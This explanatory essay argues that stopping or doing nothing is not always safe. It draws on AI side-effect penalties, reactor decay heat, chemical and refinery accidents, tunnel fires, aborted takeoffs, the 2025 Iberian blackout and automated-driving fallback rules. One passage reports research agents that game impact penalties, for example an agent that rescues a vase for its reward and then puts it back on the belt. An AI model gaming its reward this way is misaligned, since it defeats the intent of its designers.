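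Even with such a record, the blamed party may not be the one that crashes. In another of their examples, a car cuts in, the driver behind swerves to avoid it and hits a third car, and the first car is untouched. They also show that if each agent is responsible only for what is in front of it, two agents that follow this rule can turn suddenly and collide, possibly injuring someone, without either being guilty.

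### What does "doing nothing" refer to?

For a robot with its motors off, the null action is obvious. For a car halfway round a bend, it could mean at least three things:

- **Zero input.** The wheels straighten and the car leaves the road.
- **The last command.** The steering stays where it was, which works until the bend ends.
- **The current plan.** The car follows the path it had already chosen, and perhaps brakes along it.

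In the controller of Mitsch and colleagues, the robot carries on with its last command between decisions, even if that was to accelerate. If it finds no new safe path at the next decision, it brakes along the path it has already checked. The proof needs an upper limit on the time between decisions, because otherwise the controller might never run again and the robot could keep accelerating.

AI safety researchers have met this problem while trying to prevent *side effects*, the unintended damage that an AI agent does while pursuing its goal. One approach is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it changes the world too much. To measure the change, researchers need a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

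r − β · d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far the two are apart and β sets how much that matters.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it isn't causing. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the person has eaten the sushi.

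The *inaction baseline* avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. But it goes wrong if inaction leads to harm. In another simulated world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is whole. Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

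Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the result of the agent's last action with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. The agent is then penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a case where people want the agent to undo what it did. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also criticizes the stepwise baseline for preventing all undoing, good and bad.

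Both baselines rely on a null action that does no harm. Lindner and colleagues say that such an action often exists, for instance for a cleaning robot, but not for a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Going back to the starting state doesn't always help, since an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. *Low impact agency* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to enter a curve and will crash if it does nothing.

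A crash in the baseline distorts the penalty for every other action. Suppose one action takes the car all the way round the curve, and we score the resulting state from 0 to 1 by how much the agent could still achieve from it.

| What the car does | Score of the resulting state | Penalty if every change counts | Penalty if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and crashes | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
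| Steers round the curve but scrapes some parked cars | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Steers round the curve cleanly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

If every change counts, as in the method of Turner and colleagues, the cleanest drive gets the largest penalty. If only losses count, as in the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, scraping the parked cars gets no penalty, because almost anything is better than a crash. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare the future after the agent's action with the future after doing nothing, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing from then on. When each action covers only a fraction of a second, both futures on a curve soon end in a crash, so comparing them is little help in judging what the agent did.

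*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty". That is true because an agent that does nothing ends up in the baseline state, and the distance from a state to itself is zero. The penalty would therefore be zero even if not acting let a car drive off the road.

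Another baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to Armstrong and Levinstein, is the world in which nobody ever turned the agent on. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. A robot standing idle in a doorway would have no impact measured against the stepwise baseline, but it would measured against this one, because people could use the door without the robot there.

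Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy to serve as the baseline, such as one that keeps a car in its lane and slows it down. They warn that designing such a policy takes time and is not always feasible, and they call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

### A model that allows everything

Over-approximation makes a safety proof trustworthy because the model allows everything that can really happen. But if the specification is about outcomes, the same model makes it impossible to prove that inaction is safe.

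Suppose the specification is that nobody near the robot gets hurt. While the robot stands still, somebody could trip over it, a forklift could push it into a passer-by, or the ceiling could fall in. Since the model allows every possible event, the set R(u₀) of outcomes that could follow the null action includes these. Some of them are outside G, so the null action can't be proved safe, and neither can any other action.

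Now suppose that somebody has proved inaction safe, so that every outcome in R(u₀) is in G. Take any event that could really happen in which a person comes to harm while the system is idle. There are two possibilities:

1. The event is in R(u₀). Then it is also in G, which means that the specification accepts this harm. Usually this is because the specification counts only harm that the system itself causes.
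2. The event is not in R(u₀). Then the model omits something that can happen while the system is idle.

In the simplest model Mitsch and colleagues use in their proofs, obstacles never move, so nobody can walk into a stationary robot. In their model for passive safety, obstacles do move, but a collision with a stationary robot doesn't count as a safety violation.

Some idle systems are harmless. A robot in a sealed cage cannot trip anybody, and if no possible event leads to harm, the argument that inaction can cause harm does not apply. But the robot is safe because of the cage, so somebody has to check that the cage is sealed.

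A more practical objection is that no engineer wants to model every conceivable accident. *A list of core AI safety problems*, which sketches a plan for provably safe AI, concedes that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unfortunate coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, and proposes guaranteed limits on the probability of one instead. Similarly, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, recommend an extremely low but nonzero risk threshold, since practically every action carries some risk.

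I think this objection succeeds against the demand for certainty, but it gives no special status to inaction, which also has some probability of causing harm. If a car stops in a motorway lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, and one driver in 10,000 fails to react in time, the chance of a collision is about 10% in the first hour, and the total chance rises the longer the car stays there.

Bajgar and Horenovsky allow for cases where inaction is unsafe when they say that an uncertain AI system could fall back on a null action "in cases where this is safe", or else ask a human. They also say that a system should block every action if its information is too poor to tell which ones are safe. But such a system may also be unable to tell whether blocking everything is safe.

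The strongest defence of inaction is that a machine should answer only for the harm it causes. Bajgar and Horenovsky take this view and base their proposal on *negative rights*, which protect people from interference, rather than *positive rights*, which entitle people to something. They see no reason to require every AI system to provide health care. It would also be odd to call a robot vacuum cleaner unsafe because it didn't put out a fire.

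But this defence doesn't cover every case of doing nothing. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle and partly causes any resulting collision. To show that inaction never causes harm, we would have to consider how the machine got where it is, or else define causing harm so that a stationary machine can't do it, which would make the proof vacuous again.

A designer could also compare the system with a world that doesn't contain it. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes a penalty for plans that make the world diverge from a status quo in which no powerful AI system acts. Because this could lead an AI to control irrelevant things so that they go as predicted, the post also proposes making the model highly uncertain about what people will do. The best way to limit the divergence is then to leave people alone. Doing nothing incurs no such penalty, but the proposal also scores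 whether a catastrophe occurs, so an AI that did nothing would score badly if the status quo was heading for one.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar argument about regulation. The strong version of the precautionary principle is that governments should restrict anything that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is uncertain. Sunstein objects that restrictions can also cause serious harm. A ban on a pesticide may let malaria spread, and slow approval of a drug may lead to the deaths of patients who needed it. Taken literally, the principle forbids every option, including not restricting.

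Sunstein thinks that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. This is like using a model that omits what can happen to an idle system. He does not object to weaker versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. A government that follows a weaker version can compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting, and a designer can do the same if the world model describes what happens around the machine after it stops.

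## Why can shutting down a plant, a train or a reactor cause harm?

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that have a safety function, defines a safe state as a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable. The definition does not mention stopping. The fourth part of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), ties the tolerable level of risk to the current values of society.

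A note under the definition adds that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching a final one. It also says that a safe state sometimes exists "only so long as the EUC is continuously controlled", where EUC means the equipment under control. This control may be needed briefly or indefinitely. Such equipment has only a controlled invariant set, so it doesn't stay safe if left uncontrolled.

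The IEC also left the concept of fail-safe out of the standard. It considered the concept useful for fairly simple equipment with well-defined ways of failing, but inappropriate for the full range of systems that the standard covers. The older idea is still the usual one in machinery. Pilz, a maker of safety controls, says today's systems are designed to go to a state without power, and calls this the right choice wherever a stop is safe. It also warns that a hard stop may create further hazards.

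### Heat that nobody can switch off

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting uranium nuclei in a chain reaction. To shut it down, control rods move into the core and absorb neutrons, which ends the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of nuclei that have already split are radioactive, and they go on giving off *decay heat*. A standard approximation for it, which goes back to Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner in the 1940s, is

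P/P₀ = 0.0622 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where

- P is the decay heat and P₀ the reactor's thermal power before shutdown,
- t is the time since shutdown, in seconds,
- T is the time for which the reactor had been running, in seconds.

A reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW that has run for a year still gives off about 30 MW one hour after shutdown. At that point t is 3,600 and T is about 31.5 million, so the fraction is 0.0622 × (0.194 − 0.032) ≈ 0.010. The last column of the table shows how much water the core's heat can boil away at atmospheric pressure.

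| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.7% | 112 MW | 180 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 48 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 21 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW | 11 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW | 6 tonnes |

If the water runs out, the fuel heats up quickly. A core of this size holds roughly 100 tonnes of uranium dioxide, and it takes about 0.3 MJ to heat each tonne by 1 °C. If no heat escaped, 30 MW would warm the fuel by about 1 °C every second.

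Three reactors were running at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. All three shut down automatically, as intended. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. The fuel in all three reactors melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

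Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps, only open valves. Steam rose into a tank of cold water, condensed, and ran back into the reactor. Just before the flood, operators had closed a valve by hand because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed. The valves were also designed to close if a pipe broke, to keep radioactive steam from escaping. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded that the control circuit gave the same signal when it lost power, so more valves closed, at least partly. Closing them was the safe response to a broken pipe, but the pipes were intact, and it shut off the reactor's cooling.

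The automatic shutdown was still right. At full power, the three reactors produced about 6,100 MW of heat, which no emergency system could have removed. The shutdown cut the heat to a level that cooling could handle, provided that the cooling kept working for weeks.

### A batch left over the weekend

The ICMESA chemical plant at Meda, near the town of Seveso in northern Italy, made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides and disinfectants. Workers heated the raw materials in a solvent, boiled the solvent off, and finally added water, which cooled the mixture.

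Early on Saturday 10 July 1976, the plant closed for the weekend with a batch unfinished. The workers had boiled off only a small part of the solvent and had not added the water. They turned off the heating and stirrer and went home, leaving the mixture at about 158 °C. About six and a half hours later, the pressure burst a safety disc, and a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, drifted over the neighbouring towns. Nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. Thousands of animals died.

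The accident puzzled chemists at first because they thought this mixture ran out of control only at much higher temperatures. In 1981 the chemical engineer Theo Theofanous proposed in *Nature* that the steam used to heat the vessel had made its upper wall, above the liquid, much hotter than the mixture. In his account, once the stirrer stopped, heat from this wall collected in a thin layer at the liquid's surface. The layer became hot enough to start a slow reaction, which released more heat until it ran away. Trevor Kletz, a British expert on chemical accidents, traced the hot steam to the weekend closure. The steam was exhaust from a turbine, and it became hotter as other parts of the site shut down and the load on the turbine fell.

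With the heating off, doing nothing let one layer heat up while the rest of the batch stayed cool. A model with one temperature for the whole vessel would not show this, because that temperature would fall and the batch would appear safer with each hour. Keeping the batch safe would have required finishing the distillation or adding the water.

### A standby mode that needed attention

Some plants have a standby mode, in which production stops but part of the process keeps running so that the plant can restart quickly. The ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, near Los Angeles, called its cracking unit's standby mode "Safe Park". The unit exploded on 18 February 2015, two days after entering this mode. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructs the accident in *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

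A cracking unit turns heavy oil into petrol. In a reactor, the oil vaporises on contact with a hot powdered catalyst and breaks into smaller molecules. The vapour goes to a tall column, which separates the products, while the used catalyst falls into a second vessel, where air burns off its carbon coating. The exhaust gas passes through an expander, a kind of turbine, and then through a precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates that give off sparks. Valves between the two vessels keep oil vapour away from the air and the sparks.

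On 16 February the expander vibrated so strongly that the control system put the unit into Safe Park. It closed the valves, stopped the oil feed and the air blower, and blew steam into the reactor. Oil went on circulating in the column, and the precipitator stayed on. Two barriers separated the oil from the precipitator. Catalyst was meant to pile up on the closed valve and seal it, and the steam was meant to keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the column, so that no vapour could flow back. The unit was safe as long as at least one of these barriers held.

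The seal failed within minutes because abrasive catalyst had worn a gap of about 100 cm² in the valve over six years, and the catalyst ran through the gap. ExxonMobil classed the valve as safety-critical and tested it by partly closing it while the unit was running, which showed that it moved but not that it sealed.

Steam was the only barrier left. After four failed attempts to restart the expander, managers decided to open it, reusing a procedure from a similar repair in 2012. The procedure allowed the steam flow to fall as low as 0.9 tonnes an hour, and the CSB found no analysis supporting that figure. An operator asked whether it should be much higher, and a supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

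On the morning of 18 February, steam was coming out of an opened joint and workers couldn't safely go near it, so the control room cut the main steam flow from about 9 tonnes an hour to 3.4. The reduced flow was still well above the permitted minimum and higher than during the 2012 repair, which had gone without incident.

| | 2012 repair | 2015 repair |
|---|---|---|
| Main steam flow into the reactor | 2.9 tonnes an hour | 3.4 tonnes an hour |
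| Catalyst seal on the valve | Held | Lost |
| Pressure in the column, above atmospheric | About 0.3 bar | About 0.6 bar |
| Result | No oil vapour on the air side | Explosion |

The column pressure had doubled because a worn heat exchanger was leaking light oil into the column. The reduced steam flow could no longer hold back the vapour, which flowed through the valve towards the precipitator. Gas alarms on workers' clothing went off, and operators raised the steam flow to 16 tonnes an hour, but the vapour had already got past the steam. At 8:48 a.m. it exploded. Four contract workers needed first aid for injuries suffered while fleeing, and a large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic.

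Standby had also removed a protection that the unit has when running. In Safe Park, the vessel where air burns off the carbon was too cool to burn the leaking vapour, so the vapour reached the sparks.

ExxonMobil had written procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for staying in it. When its staff reviewed what would happen if the valve wore out, they considered only normal operation and listed financial loss as the only consequence. They also relied on valve position and steam flow, which were indirect readings. The CSB suggests measuring the catalyst height and the pressure difference between the reactor and the column, and shutting down the whole unit if either falls too low.

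ExxonMobil could have shut the unit down completely when the seal failed. The CSB gives four reasons why it kept the unit in Safe Park instead: restarting from there is faster, the company believed that a full shutdown might expose its staff to greater hazards, nobody had analysed the consequences of relying on steam alone, and no procedure required a shutdown. Concern about the hazards of a full shutdown is reasonable in general, but ExxonMobil could not compare the two options because it had not estimated the risk of staying in Safe Park with steam as the only barrier. The refinery, by then under a new owner, later wrote a Safe Park procedure and, the CSB records, changed the controls so that the precipitator switches off when the air blower stops.

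### Nowhere good to stop

Stopping a machine can cause harm if it stops in the wrong place. Early on 6 November 1972, a fire broke out in the dining car of a Japanese night express inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 km long. The crew stopped the train, as the rules required, and tried to uncouple the burning car. The fire then cut the power, so the rest of the train couldn't leave. Thirty people died and about 700 were injured, mostly from smoke.

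Three years earlier, another night train had caught fire in the same tunnel. Its crew broke the rule and drove out into the open, where firefighters put out the fire and nobody died. The railway disciplined the crew. After the 1972 fire, engineers set fire to carriages on moving test trains, and Japanese National Railways changed its rules so that a burning train keeps going until it has left the tunnel.

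European Union rules now similarly require passenger trains approved for the longest tunnels to keep their brakes and motors working for 15 minutes at 80 km/h or more with a fire on board. That is long enough to cover 20 km. Trains usually need duplicated equipment to do this.

A plan to keep moving can also fail. When a lorry caught fire on a shuttle train in the Channel Tunnel in 1996, the plan was to drive through to England. A warning light then indicated a fault that might derail the train, so the driver stopped, and smoke surrounded the passengers' carriage. All 34 people on board survived. The driver's rules required him to keep going in a fire but stop for a possible derailment.

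Abandoning a take-off is dangerous when too little runway is left to stop. Before each flight the crew works out V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to abandon the take-off and still stop on the runway. If an engine fails above V1, the pilot must take off with the remaining engines.

Suppose an aircraft on a 2,700 m runway accelerates at 2 m/s², takes 2 seconds to switch from accelerating to braking, and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the pilot decides to stop at 75 m/s, the aircraft has already used 1,406 m. It covers another 150 m during the switch and 1,125 m while braking, so it stops after 2,681 m, 19 m before the end of the runway. If the pilot decides at 80 m/s, the aircraft runs off the end at 41 m/s, or about 150 km/h. If the pilot decides at 85 m/s, about 5 seconds after reaching 75 m/s, it runs off at 60 m/s, or about 216 km/h.

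V1 must also be high enough for the aircraft to take off safely if an engine fails at that speed. On a short runway, a heavy aircraft may have no speed that satisfies both conditions, which would create a dilemma zone like the one at a yellow light. The operator prevents this before the flight by carrying less weight or using a longer runway.

In 2008, several tyres of a Learjet 60 burst during takeoff from Columbia, South Carolina. The captain tried to stop after V1, the aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire, and four of the six people on board died. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board named both the poorly maintained tyres and the captain's late decision in the probable cause. The damage had also led the control system to treat the aircraft as airborne, so the engines pushed it forwards while the crew tried to slow it down.

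The rule against stopping a takeoff after V1 assumes that the aircraft can fly. In 2017, an MD-83 at Willow Run airport in Michigan could not lift its nose because part of its tail had jammed. The captain abandoned the takeoff well after V1, and the aircraft overran the runway, but everybody on board survived. Taking off would probably have been impossible, so stopping late was safer than continuing.

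### When many machines stop at once

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Nearly every disconnection in the minute before the blackout protected some piece of equipment. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes the event in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

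The voltage of a power grid depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce it, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so a plant that disconnected stopped absorbing it.

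Each plant also has a protective device that disconnects it when the voltage gets too high, because excessive voltage can destroy its equipment. Disconnection is a safe state for the plant, but it raises the voltage on the grid, which can push the next plant over its limit.

One plant disconnecting can cause others to disconnect. In a simple example, five plants have voltage limits of 435, 436, 437, 438 and 439 kV, and each disconnection raises the grid voltage by 2 kV. A disturbance pushes the voltage to 435 kV, so the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 437 kV. The second and third then disconnect, which raises it to 441 kV, and the last two disconnect as well. The grid collapses even though every plant followed its rule, "disconnect when the voltage reaches the limit". If all five limits had been 440 kV, none of the plants would have disconnected.

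In Spain the final cascade took less than half a minute:

- At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada.
- At 12:33:16, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, 928 MW disconnected in several provinces.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

The three losses add up to 2,010 MW, about 8% of Spain's consumption at the time, which the trade publication Digital Substation gives as 25,638 MW. *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the panel's report, puts the total at more than 2,500 MW, including earlier, smaller losses.

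Some of these plants did not need to disconnect when they did. The panel found that protective devices at some plants were set to trip below the voltage the rules required the plants to withstand, and that some tripped immediately instead of allowing time for a brief spike to pass. But the rules also left little margin, because Spain let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

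Another protective measure then made no difference. Grids automatically cut off some customers when the frequency falls, because a falling frequency normally means that generation is too low. These cutoffs worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but they address a shortage of power and do not lower an excessive voltage.

Companies disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, says the accumulated disturbances went far beyond the N−1 criterion, the usual rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. The research institute EPRI, in a review sponsored by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, points to shared substations through which many renewable plants connect to the grid. Overvoltage protection disconnected these substations, which also disconnected the plants behind them. The ENTSO-E panel found no single cause and does not assign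 liability. All three accounts include a cascade of generators shutting down, so the dispute does not affect the point that stopping can cause harm.

The shutdown was also hard to reverse, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from their own power stations failed, and those regions had to wait for electricity from their neighbours. Some areas of Spain had no electricity for up to 16 hours, and parts of Portugal for up to 12. Overvoltage protection is still useful, because a burnt-out transformer can take far longer than a day to replace. The panel recommends checking the settings and requiring small solar installations to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.

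### Are emergency stops worth it?

Starting and stopping are dangerous times for an industrial plant. A process accident is often said to be about five times as likely during start-up as during normal running, a figure usually traced to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. French safety studies from 1990 attributed about a third of the estimated risk of core damage at one standard type of reactor, and about half at another, to periods when the reactor was shut down. During those periods, some safety equipment is out of service for maintenance.

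These figures don't show that stopping is a mistake. The first concerns start-up, which counts against stopping only if the plant would otherwise have kept running. Plants often shut down because something has already gone wrong, so accidents during an emergency shutdown may come from the original fault. A fair comparison would require knowing what would have happened if the plant had kept running.

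The 2011 earthquake in Japan was close to a test of emergency shutdown. Eleven reactors at four power stations shut down automatically that afternoon. Eight then cooled down without damage to the fuel, but cooling failed at the other three, all at Fukushima Daiichi. Onagawa, which was closer to the epicentre, kept one of its connections to the grid and could go on cooling its three reactors.

A simple calculation shows when an automatic stop does more good than harm. Suppose a plant's protective system makes d necessary stops a year, each of which prevents an accident, and f false ones. Let h be the probability that a stop itself causes an accident of the same severity. The system prevents d accidents a year and causes (d + f)h, so it reduces the total if

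h < d/(d + f)

The right-hand side is the share of stops that were necessary. If a plant would reach a dangerous pressure once in 10 years, its protective system responds correctly 99 times out of 100, and a false stop happens every 2 years, the share is 0.099/0.599, or about 17%. The harm from stopping a lathe or a conveyor belt is far less than 17% of the harm a stop can prevent, so designers have good reason to stop such machines when in doubt. If the plant would reach the dangerous pressure only once in 1,000 years, the share falls to about 0.2%, and the risks of stopping matter much more.

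Emergency stops are also easier to make reliable than continued operation. In many reactors, the control rods fall into the core under their own weight when the power fails, which ends the chain reaction. The calculation leaves out this advantage and the extra time that a stop gives people to find the fault.

The usual measures of reliability assume that h is close to zero. The IEC definitions, which the industrial controls maker Schneider Electric reproduces in a glossary, count a fault as a "safe failure" if it makes a safety function more likely to stop the equipment for no reason. The *safe failure fraction* is the share of safe failures among all failures. A device with 10 dangerous and 10 safe failures per billion hours has a fraction of 50%. A second device with 10 dangerous and 90 safe failures scores 90%, although it is just as likely to fail when needed and stops the equipment for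 no reason nine times as often. Stopping a lathe this way loses some production, but when a Spanish solar plant disconnected before it had to, the harm fell on everyone else on the grid.

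## What is a minimal risk condition, and who decides what counts as minimal?

A self-driving car also needs a safe state to go to, because a sensor can fail or snow can hide the lane markings during a trip. Engineers call this state a *minimal risk condition* and the driving that leads to it a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

The vocabulary comes from J3016, a document published by SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. From level 3 upwards, an *automated driving system* does all the driving while it is switched on. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. A level 4 system must work without that person, but only within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its manufacturer designed it for. A level 5 system has no such limits.

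*Fallback* is the response when the system can't go on driving normally. The international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres is ISO 23793-1, published as ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024). It gives three examples of events that trigger fallback:

- Part of the driving system or the vehicle fails.
- A car at level 3 or 4 is about to leave its operational design domain.
- At level 3, the person does not take over when asked.

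The system then picks a manoeuvre and brings the car to a stop. Once the manoeuvre has started, the system can't return to normal driving on its own. The aim is the safest achievable stop, not the quickest, so the manoeuvre is not an emergency stop. It may break traffic rules, for example by ending in a traffic lane.

### Does the car have to stop?

In 2018, J3016 defined a minimal risk condition only as "a condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't complete its trip. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, quotes this wording and notes that it gives no criteria for judging whether a particular condition is acceptable. The 2021 edition of J3016 changed the phrase to "stable, stopped condition".

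The British standards body BSI had already made the same change in its own vocabulary. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists all five versions of its definition, of which only the first required an actual minimum. In the European Union, the FAME project maintains a shared vocabulary for automated driving, and its *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) also uses "stable and stopped". In the United States, Nevada Administrative Code's *Section 482B.Sec. 5* (2023) defines the term for one class of driverless vehicle and does not require a stop.

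| Text | What the vehicle should reach | Must it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| J3016, June 2018 | A condition that reduces the risk of a crash | Not stated |
| BSI, January 2020 | A state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised" | Not stated |
| BSI, June 2020 | A "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash | Yes |
| J3016, 2021 | A "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash | Yes |
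| BSI, March 2022 | The same, but for "a collision or other loss" | Yes |
| FAME, 2023 | A "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash | Yes |
| Nevada, August 2023 | A "reasonably safe state" | Not necessarily |

Under the newer wording, a car that drives home at a reduced 40 km/h has not reached a minimal risk condition until it parks. But the wording does not specify where the car should stop. BSI gives two examples that fit its definition: a car with a minor sensor fault that pulls onto the hard shoulder and switches on its hazard lights, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged sensor that stops where it is.

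"Reduces" is also a weak requirement, since it doesn't specify what the risk must be lower than. Almost any controlled stop is less risky than continuing to drive blind at full speed.

### Straight ahead, in the lane or on the shoulder

ISO 23793-1 divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest types, which both end in a lane. In a *straight stop* (type 1) the car brakes without following the lane. In an *in-lane stop* (type 2) it also steers to stay between the lane markings.

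The difference matters on a bend. A car that brakes from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² needs about 112 m to stop. If the road curves with a radius of 1,000 m and the car goes straight, it drifts sideways by about 112²/(2 × 1,000) ≈ 6.3 m, more than the width of a lane. It can therefore end up in the next lane, on the shoulder or against a barrier.

A stop on the shoulder needs more of the car to be working. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium lists steering, brakes, propulsion and the ability to detect and respond to other road users. So one simple way to choose is to take the most demanding manoeuvre that the remaining equipment can still perform:

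1. If the car can steer, brake, accelerate and see the lanes it has to cross, it stops on the shoulder.
2. If it can only see and follow its own lane, it stops there.
3. If it can only brake, it stops straight ahead.

ISO's selection rules are more general than this. The system should choose the type of manoeuvre that best reduces the risk, given the state of the car and the traffic, and may switch types partway through. The standard does not cover how a system detects a fault or decides to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the triggers.

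Stops that present the same obstacle to a driver approaching from behind can be classified differently depending on what caused them. Suppose a car is stopped in a traffic lane. If the driving system stopped it there because an axle broke, the car is in a minimal risk condition. If a cloud of insects blocked the sensors and disabled the driving system, the consortium calls the stop a *failure mitigation strategy*, a last resort carried out by the vehicle rather than by its driving system. If a passenger pressed an emergency button, the stop is neither.

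### Smith's objection

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has written widely about J3016, argues in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that the term "minimal risk condition" covers two ideas. The *attainable* one is the best state that the driving system can reach given its limits and faults. The *expected* one is the best state that a working driving system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road.

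Let E be the set of stopping places that the vehicle and the road allow, and A the smaller set that the driving system can reach. The expected condition is the least risky place in E, and the attainable condition is the least risky place in A. If A does not include the least risky place in E, the driving system has failed, even if it then stops at the least risky place in A.

Smith gives three examples in which a level 4 car stops in a traffic lane:

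- **The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic.** No driving system could reach the shoulder, so the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition.
- **A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road.** Again, nobody could do better than stop in the lane.
- **A collision with a deer destroys important sensors.** The car can still move and the shoulder is free, but the system can't tell whether the way is clear. The lane is the attainable condition and the shoulder is the expected one.

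J3016 allows the minimal risk condition to vary with the type of system failure, which corresponds to the attainable version. Smith shows that this makes the definition of level 4 circular. A level 4 system is one that can be relied on to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If that condition is whatever the system can manage, then every system that reliably stops is level 4, including one that can only ever stop in its own lane, and level 3 disappears. The requirement is then like a specification that accepts every run, which any system satisfies.

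He instead proposes a minimum standard, under which the car is expected to stop outside the traffic lanes unless the vehicle or the surroundings make that impossible. A manufacturer who calls a system level 4 would then be promising that it will reliably do so. A missing backup battery would no longer lower the standard the car has to meet.

The proposal needs a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which Smith admits is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, might belong to either. If a manufacturer could classify a weak part as "vehicle", its failure would excuse a stop in the lane. This difficulty already exists in J3016, which uses the same boundary to separate fallback from failure mitigation, but more would depend on the boundary under Smith's floor.

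In comments to the federal road safety agency, the American association of motor vehicle administrators (AAMVA, 2026) similarly asked for clear, testable criteria at the boundary between levels 3 and 4, including commonly recognised requirements for reaching a minimal risk condition.

### What the 2026 rules leave to manufacturers

The comments concerned a draft of the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The systems must also match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet binding. According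 to the United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless member countries block it within six months.

The drafters preferred the term *mitigated risk condition*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one drafting paper, records a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the tables. The new term fits the definitions better because they require risk to be reduced, not minimized.

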